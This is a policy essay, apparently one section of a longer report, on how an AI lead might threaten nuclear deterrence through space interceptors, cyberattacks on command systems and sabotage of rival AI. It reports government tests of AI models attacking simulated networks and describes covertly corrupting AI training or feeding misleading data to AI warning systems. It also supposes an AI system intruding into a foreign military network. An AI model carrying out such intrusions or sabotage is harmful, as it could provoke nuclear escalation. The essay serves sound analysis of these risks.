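The US Air Force began studying interceptors in orbit in 1961. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative revived the idea in the 1980s and led to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for 4,600 small satellites that would each find and ram a missile. Its supporters assumed the satellites would have about 600 seconds to reach a large Soviet missile, but Stein and colleagues calculate that the missile's engines burned for around 250 seconds, after which it began releasing its ten warheads. The United States canceled the program in 1993.

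In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defense, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. Launches have become far cheaper since the 1990s, and the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) argues that space-based interceptors, an old idea, may now be viable. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the US Space Force has given 12 companies contracts worth $3.2 billion and wants to demonstrate a space-based interceptor by 2028. The administration estimates that the whole system will cost about $185 billion.

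The Congressional Budget Office, which is independent of the administration, estimated in May 2026 that a missile defence system meeting the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has not published its design, so the office based its estimate on its own. That design has 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage ten missiles at once with two shots at each. Air resistance would bring each interceptor down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000. The orbital interceptors would account for $743 billion of the total cost. TWZ quotes the office as saying that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the forces they already have.

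That is about $74 billion for each missile the system could engage at once, while the American Physical Society estimates that adding a missile to an attack costs about $20 million. Launches account for less than 5 percent of the estimate and satellites for most of the rest, so most of the cost is the kind Pimpale expects AI to reduce. But even his tenfold saving would leave the defender spending several hundred dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. Stein and colleagues, using a price per interceptor that they call unrealistically low, still find that the United States would need at least several thousand interceptors against China's silos.

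The satellites would also be vulnerable. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Grego and RAND's David Mosher said interceptors would have to orbit so low that short-range missiles could hit them. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles interceptors for about a fortieth of what the interceptors cost.

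### Five warheads out of a hundred

If a missile defense has a 95 percent chance of stopping each of 100 incoming warheads, five will get through on average. The chance of stopping all 100 is about 0.6 percent if failures are independent. The American Physical Society estimates that one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, so five could kill about five million.

No country has shown that it can stop 95 percent of such an attack. Aschenbrenner cites a 99 percent success rate against Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, but that attack included many slow drones and cruise missiles. According to the American Physical Society, Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, roughly half of which failed on their own, and Israel and its partners stopped an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the rest. They had advance warning, and the missiles flew less than half as fast as an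 intercontinental warhead. At that interception rate, 20 to 40 of the 100 warheads would land.

The interception failures might instead be related, for instance if the leader's AI kept misidentifying the same new decoy. A defense that stops 95 percent of warheads on average could then stop all of them in 19 wars out of 20 and none in the other.

### Weapons that go around the defense

Missile defenses protect only against weapons that follow expected paths. President Putin has suggested that Sarmat, Russia's new heavy missile, can reach the United States over the South Pole, away from most American radars. Interceptors in orbit could still attack it soon after launch. A cruise missile stays low in the atmosphere for its whole flight, so interceptors built to hit warheads in space cannot reach it.

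Russia's Poseidon is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo, meant to cross an ocean and explode near a coastal city. Because it travels underwater, nothing in Golden Dome could stop it. The American Physical Society includes it among the weapons that Putin announced as answers to American missile defense, and in October 2025 he said that Russia had tested one with its reactor running. At 100 kilometers an hour, a Poseidon would need about three days to cover 7,000 kilometers, but retaliation does not have to be fast.

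Poseidon is less useful if the leader strikes first, because Russia has very few submarines that can carry it and the leader could try to destroy them in port. A large, fast torpedo is also noisy, so better underwater sensors would threaten it more than they would threaten a slow missile submarine. Poseidon can therefore supplement Russia's other forces but not replace them. Even so, to be safe, the leader would have to build an undersea defense as well as one in space.

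### What a nuclear command system has to do

An attacker might not need to shoot down missiles if it could prevent the order to launch them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of an attack, help leaders decide how to respond and carry their orders to the forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five functions that American doctrine assigns to nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

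Nuclear command systems must work when the president orders a launch and must prevent a launch at any other time. To block retaliation, an attacker has to stop launch orders from reaching any of the nuclear forces. The United States has deep bunkers for its commanders and aircraft that can take over if the bunkers are destroyed. Some of those aircraft can launch silo missiles by radio and send very-low-frequency signals to submerged submarines through a trailing wire several kilometers long. Russia also has deep bunkers, including one under a mountain in the Urals. A bunker's antennas are easier to destroy than the bunker itself, and an aircraft must eventually land, but an attacker would have to disable both the bunkers and the aircraft at the same time.

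Britain's missile submarines can retaliate even if no order arrives. Each prime minister handwrites four identical letters, one for a safe on each submarine. If the commander concludes that Britain has been destroyed and its leaders are dead, he opens the letter and follows it. The instructions are secret, and the crew can fire without a code from shore. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks was whether BBC Radio 4 was still on the air. An attacker that silenced British communications would therefore risk triggering the retaliation it wanted to prevent.

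The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose in the 1980s, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. As former Soviet officers have described it, the leadership activates Perimeter in a crisis. If sensors then detect nuclear explosions and the system loses contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker can launch rockets that fly over the country and broadcast the firing order to the surviving missiles. According to most accounts, people still carry out the final step. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law goes further, at least on paper, by calling for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system.

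A state can also authorize its commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower did so in the late 1950s for cases in which an attack made it impossible to reach him or left no time to try. Arrangements like these make attacks on the top of the command system much less useful, but they increase the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

### Where command systems are open to attack

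Two works that predate the latest AI models argued that nuclear command systems are more vulnerable than their redundancy suggests. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) showed that nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share the same satellites and networks. American satellites that warn of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles, so an opponent in a conventional war would have a reason to disable them. Herbert Lin's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) argued that governments make command systems harder to secure each time they modernize them by adding features and connections.

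Evidence suggests that military software is often insecure. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that Pentagon testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development they examined, often using fairly simple tools. However, these were mostly conventional weapons, and the testers were authorised to examine them.

Adding AI to a command system could create another weakness. Shanahan found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but he expected this to happen within a decade, and AI to spread sooner through the intelligence networks around them. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as already racing to add it. Shanahan warns that an opponent could feed such systems misleading data and that the errors could spread from one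 system to the next. The leader in AI could find it particularly easy to fool a laggard that relied on older AI to interpret its radar data.

### What tests of AI hacking show

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. In one test, a model must take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours by the institute's estimate. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AI has improved since then, so the best current systems can probably do more.

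No one defended the simulated network, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Nuclear command systems also differ from the simulated network in other ways. Many have no connection to the internet. Some are old or custom-built, so an AI has few public examples to learn from. Until 2019, one of the American networks for sending launch orders used eight-inch floppy disks. Parts of the chain, such as a radio signal that a crew decodes by hand, may contain no software to attack.

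The leader could not safely practice on the real system either, because a failed intrusion might reveal the plan or provoke a war. A successful intrusion would have to stay hidden for months or years, then work on the first attempt, at one particular moment, across every route an order could take.

Isolating a command system from the internet does not fully protect it. Stuxnet, a program that analysts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control network had no internet connection. Its makers reportedly tested it first on copies of the machines. A state with excellent AI and good spies might similarly copy part of a rival's command system to test an attack. But Stuxnet could do its damage slowly, it left most of the plant working, and the world learned of it in 2010. An attacker that blocked most of a rival's launch orders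 would still face retaliation from the forces that received theirs.

Pimpale also thinks AI is unlikely to disable warning systems outright. He expects it could confuse or delay them, or make their owners trust them less.

### How partial successes add up

A short delay could be enough to stop the laggard from launching its silo missiles before they are hit. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low, fast path could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes. Suppose the laggard needs two minutes to detect the attack, three to confirm it, three to decide and one to send the order. It would launch its silo missiles with a minute to spare. If corrupted data made confirmation take two minutes longer, it would lose them. The same delay would make no difference to a submarine at sea, whose crew can fire days later.

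Missile defense helps in a similar way, because the better it is, the less thorough the first strike has to be. The number of warheads the leader should expect to land on its territory is

survivors × share that fire × share that get past the defense

The table applies this to a laggard with 600 warheads, slightly fewer than China has. It shows how many warheads could survive the strike if the leader were willing to accept an average of one hit in retaliation.

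| Survivors that never fire | Launched warheads stopped | Survivors the leader could allow | Share of 600 it must destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 99.8% |
| Half | None | 2 | 99.7% |
| None | 80% | 5 | 99.2% |
| Half | 80% | 10 | 98.3% |
| Half | 95% | 40 | 93.3% |

The large difference between one surviving warhead and 40 is the main reason to take imperfect defenses and cyberattacks seriously. A system that could engage only ten missiles would fail against Russia's whole force but might handle what remained of China's. However, 40 warheads is a small margin, since one fully loaded Russian submarine can carry about twice as many. Even an average of one warhead landing is far from safe. In the last row, the chance that at least one lands is about 64 percent.

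Disrupting the command system could also make missile defense cheaper. Orbiting interceptors struggle most against missiles launched together. According to the American Physical Society, new satellites move into position about every 200 seconds, so the defense can treat launches spaced further apart than that as separate attacks. If confused orders caused ten solid-fuel missiles to launch several minutes apart, the leader would need roughly 1,600 interceptors in orbit instead of 16,000. This may be the most dangerous combination for a laggard that relies on land-based missiles and central control, though a submarine crew following written orders kept on board could still launch all its missiles at once.

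The leader could not count on all these successes happening at once. If the laggard discovered the intrusion into its command system, it might send out its trucks and submarines and let its commanders fire without further orders. The leader would then have to find more targets and stop more missiles, with a defense sized for only a handful of surviving missiles.

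## What states do when they doubt their deterrent

A laggard may send out its missile trucks or let its commanders fire without orders as soon as its government doubts that its forces would survive an attack, even if they still would.

Doubt also restores the fear of a rival's gains that a secure deterrent is supposed to remove. In Van Evera's argument, a declining power can stay calm because it expects to be as hard to conquer in ten years as it is today. Suppose instead that a state trailing in AI sees a 10 percent chance that its rival's lead will one day make a disarming strike possible, and that each year the lead grows adds two percentage points. Every new chip factory or data center in the leading state then matters to the trailing state, even though no first strike could succeed this year or next. The trailing state also has reason to respond early, because submarines and missiles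 take years to build.

These fears may be wrong. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is not at all clear that AI could give any state a decisive strategic advantage, but they warn that foreign governments might worry about it anyway. Governments may also overestimate how much of a rival country's AI its armed forces control. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts, who treated the success of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

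### More warheads and more places to hide them

The simplest response is to build more weapons. If the leader can destroy 95 percent of the laggard's warheads, an arsenal of 600 leaves 30 survivors and an arsenal of 1,500 leaves 75. But if better AI raises the leader's success rate to 99 percent, only 15 of the 1,500 survive. More warheads therefore protect the laggard only temporarily if the leader keeps improving. They also alarm the leader, which cannot be sure whether the new weapons are for retaliation or for a first strike.

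Extra submarines and missile trucks do more to help the arsenal survive, because the leader has to find them before it can strike them. However, they also put more live warheads at sea and on the roads, with more crews handling them. If the laggard keeps its trucks in garrison to avoid that risk, sending them out in a crisis can look like preparation for war.

A small nuclear power might also be tempted to use uncrewed aircraft or submarines, which could stay out for months. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) notes that such craft could make a small force more survivable. The danger is that nobody on board could make a judgment if something went wrong. Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States decided against the idea for its new B-21, and in 2016 the general in charge of US bombers said he liked having "the man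 in the loop".

### Firing early or without orders

Launch on warning means launching retaliation once sensors report an attack, before it lands. It protects silo missiles that would otherwise be lost, and it adds little expense for a state that already has warning satellites, but it could start a war by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that this was an error and reported a malfunction. Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles.

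Suppose false alarms this convincing occur once every 20 years, and a state that relies on launch on warning fires in response to one in 50. Its chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake is 0.1 percent a year, or about 3 percent over 30 years. A state that waits for the first explosions before retaliating avoids this risk, but it must be confident that enough of its forces would survive the attack.

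AI could make launch on warning safer or more dangerous. Horowitz points out that faster detection would give leaders more time to think. But too few real nuclear attacks have occurred to train a warning system, so engineers would have to use simulated ones, and an enemy might learn to fool the system. Operators might also trust it too much. In experiments that Horowitz cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it missed and followed its advice when it was wrong.

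Nazir and Imtiaz describe a proposal to design warning systems so that unusual data slows the process down, which would give an officer in Petrov's position more time. But the state most likely to need the delay, a laggard that expects to lose its silos within ten minutes, might refuse it.

Delegated launch authority and partly automated systems such as Perimeter increase the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. They also have to be made known to the rival to deter an attack on the leadership, so a government that relies on them must reveal how little control it would keep over a launch.

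Horowitz expects states to take these risks when they lack confidence in their second strike. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) makes the same argument. He adds that autocrats may find automation attractive because it makes them less dependent on soldiers who might disobey. His theory fits the behavior of the United States, which has promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to nuclear use, and of Russia, which has been more interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons. But two countries are very little evidence, and Horowitz acknowledges that it is too early for a real test. He also sees reason for doubt because armed forces generally want full control over their most destructive weapons.

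### Attacking the leader's satellites

A laggard that depends on missile trucks could try to destroy the satellites that track them. It could shoot down a few large satellites with missiles, but shooting down thousands of small ones individually would be very expensive. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Such a weapon could disable many satellites at once, including those of Russia's partners.

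To protect its trucks, the laggard would have to attack before the leader launched its missiles. If the laggard also disabled satellites that warn of nuclear launches, the leader might decide to act first.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The laggard could instead try to stop the leader's AI from improving. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the major powers can already do this to one another. They call the resulting condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

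Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe actions, starting with spying. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt an AI system during training. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling, missile strikes on the building, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. The group thinks missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. Training outcomes are hard to predict even without interference, so a saboteur could make the damage look like an ordinary failure.

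The leader could put its data centers underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Building underground would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. To make MAIM more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance which actions would bring which responses, build data centers far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They also favor inspections, so that rivals do not attack a facility that only runs consumer services.

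Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were among the early critics of comparing MAIM with mutual assured destruction. An important weakness of the comparison is that nuclear retaliation answers an attack that has already happened, while sabotage under MAIM would have to come before the leading state had done anything to its rival. The rival would have to act on a guess about what the leader's AI would soon be able to do. Because AI improves in many small steps, the rival might attack ordinary commercial research or wait until it was too late.

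Sabotage may also achieve too little, as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in their 2025 essay *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. If the leader is a year ahead and each successful attack sets it back three months, the laggard needs four to catch up. After the first, the leader would improve its security and store copies of its models in more places.

The leader could also retaliate against sabotage by destroying the laggard's data centers or using its stronger conventional forces, unless it feared nuclear escalation. MAIM therefore works best for a laggard whose nuclear deterrent is still secure, even though such a state needs it least. Sabotage is more plausible as an early way for that state to slow a rival's progress and protect its deterrent than as a substitute for a deterrent it has already lost.

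A laggard might still take the risk if it expected waiting to end in subjugation. Tan's attack formula assumed that a state loses nothing by waiting. Let q be the chance that waiting ends in subjugation, L the loss this would bring, w the chance that sabotage starts a nuclear war, and D the damage from that war. If sabotage would certainly remove the danger and had no other costs, it would be better than waiting when

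w < qL / D

If subjugation is half as bad as nuclear war, a laggard that puts q at 2 percent will accept up to a 1 percent risk of war from sabotage, and one that puts q at 40 percent will accept up to 20 percent. If sabotage has only a 50 percent chance of working, the 20 percent limit falls to about 11 percent.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who rate it most likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

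### China's buildup

China is the best current example of a major power that seems to have doubted its deterrent. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile to be in the low 200s in 2020 and in the low 600s at the end of 2024. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon said production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI's independent estimates rose from 350 warheads in January 2022 to 600 in January 2025, and then by only 20 over the following year.

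The timing makes AI an unlikely cause. In 2021, independent researchers using commercial satellite images found three new missile fields with about 320 silos in total. Work on the first had started by 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT brought AI to most governments' attention, and Beijing must have made the decision before work began.

Chinese officials say little about the buildup and maintain that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires. They say much more about American weapons. In May 2025 China and Russia said in a joint statement that Golden Dome was deeply destabilizing, and they objected to American plans for destroying missiles before launch. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan studied Chinese-language sources for a 2023 article in *International Security* and found concern about missile defenses, accurate conventional weapons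 and an apparently lower American threshold for nuclear use.

AI does appear in Chinese discussions of nuclear strategy. Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese military thinking, argued in 2018 that analysts there worried about autonomous systems making a surprise attack easier. This worry added to older fears about surveillance and precision weapons. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gave a different explanation for China's nuclear buildup in a 2024 study, arguing that political beliefs mattered more than military calculations, particularly the belief that a larger arsenal would make Washington accept China's rise.

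The Chinese case moderately supports the idea that states build more weapons when a rival's technology threatens their deterrent, but it is weak evidence about AI specifically. It also shows that states do not always respond quickly when they doubt their deterrent. China kept a small and fairly vulnerable arsenal for decades, and its large silo fields appeared almost twenty years after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002. An AI lead that grew over a few years would leave a state much less time to decide how to respond.

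### The end of New START

Doubts about a deterrent are harder to settle when rivals disclose less about their forces. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each and allowed inspections. When it expired in February 2026, the two governments reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026).

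The talks produced no replacement. Russia had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that by August there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. The next month, Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

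The United States, Russia and China want different things from a new treaty. In October the Kremlin called for urgent negotiations but said it could not ignore British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. China resists joining because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries', as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) explains. In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi had met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). They also reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, but neither statement limits any weapons.

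The former treaty partners could expand their deployed arsenals quickly without making new warheads. SIPRI estimates that the United States has about 1,900 warheads in storage and Russia about 2,600, although many of Russia's are for short-range weapons. If Washington loaded some of its stored warheads onto missiles to counter China's growing arsenal, it would also increase the threat to Russia's silos.

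### States with small arsenals

A small nuclear power has fewer good responses. If an attacker destroys 95 percent of North Korea's 60 or so warheads, three survive, and some of those might fail or be intercepted. North Korea cannot outbuild the United States, so it has more reason to rely on early or automatic launch. Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be tempted by automation.

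Pakistan's main rival is India, which is not an AI leader but could buy or borrow AI from one. Nazir and Imtiaz, two Pakistani scholars, report that an Indian officer claimed 94 percent accuracy for an AI targeting system used in the May 2025 fighting. At that rate, about one target in 17 would be wrong, and a mistaken strike could hit a missile that Pakistan might arm with a nuclear warhead. During the same conflict, people shared a fake recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. Pakistan has warned the UN General Assembly about using AI in nuclear weapon systems, but it would struggle to show restraint if it feared for its own forces.

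VietNamNet reports that in 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced plans to enlarge France's nuclear arsenal and stop publishing its size. He also suggested that French nuclear weapons could be deployed in other European countries. Hiding an arsenal's size makes a disarming attack harder to plan, but rivals may assume the arsenal is larger than it is.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

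An AI leader has reason to calm these fears, since it would be the target of any sabotage or preventive attack. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Partial reassurance can be enough. In the example above, if sabotage carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, the laggard would hold back as long as it thought the chance of subjugation was below 20 percent.

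Patell and Guest identify two main obstacles. First, a promise made today has to hold after the leading state has become far more powerful, when breaking it might have very few consequences. Second, that state's intentions could change, because of an election or because gaining power changed what its government wanted.

Some large up-front sacrifices would therefore not show that a leader is peaceful. In the model, a leader that secretly planned to overrun its rivals would make the same sacrifices, because it would also want to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive leader would gain. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be enough when the gain is world dominance.

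They think the United States could start on some modest measures now. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more control over first strikes and covert operations, and instruct its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Each would make it somewhat harder to decide suddenly to attack. But developers cannot yet make AI systems follow such instructions reliably, and a rival would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret systems without them.

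Their more speculative ideas would give a rival firmer protection. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build missiles that switch off when they enter a rival's airspace. Patell and Guest think a missile could detect its own location more reliably than it could detect whether the other side had attacked first. They think Washington is very unlikely to accept such constraints today, and the constraints would help little if it could build other weapons without them.

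Reassurance is harder the more certain rivals are that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure of both, which is the more realistic assumption. Their approach could work better if the leader also limited the weapons needed for a disarming strike, since rivals can count interceptors in orbit much more easily than they can inspect what an AI model can do. With Golden Dome, the United States would be expanding its interceptors instead of limiting them.

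### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Agreements are the least dangerous response for a laggard, but they protect it only if the leader keeps them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nazir and Imtiaz note that the statement covered the final decision to launch but not AI that might shape what leaders see and hear beforehand. It also required little change from the United States, which had adopted the same policy in 2022. Horowitz expects states with insecure deterrents to be less willing to make such a pledge, because automatic launch is more useful to them.

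The two governments discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later, the governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

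In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the AI dialogue with China had begun. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent cautioned that neither country should have illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

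None of these aims would limit the sensors, interceptors or accurate missiles that could threaten China's deterrent. Kimball had urged Trump and Xi to open talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems, which would have addressed the problem more directly. The warning channel could still be useful. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese military network, a quick call might keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as the start of a disarming attack, provided Beijing believed the explanation.
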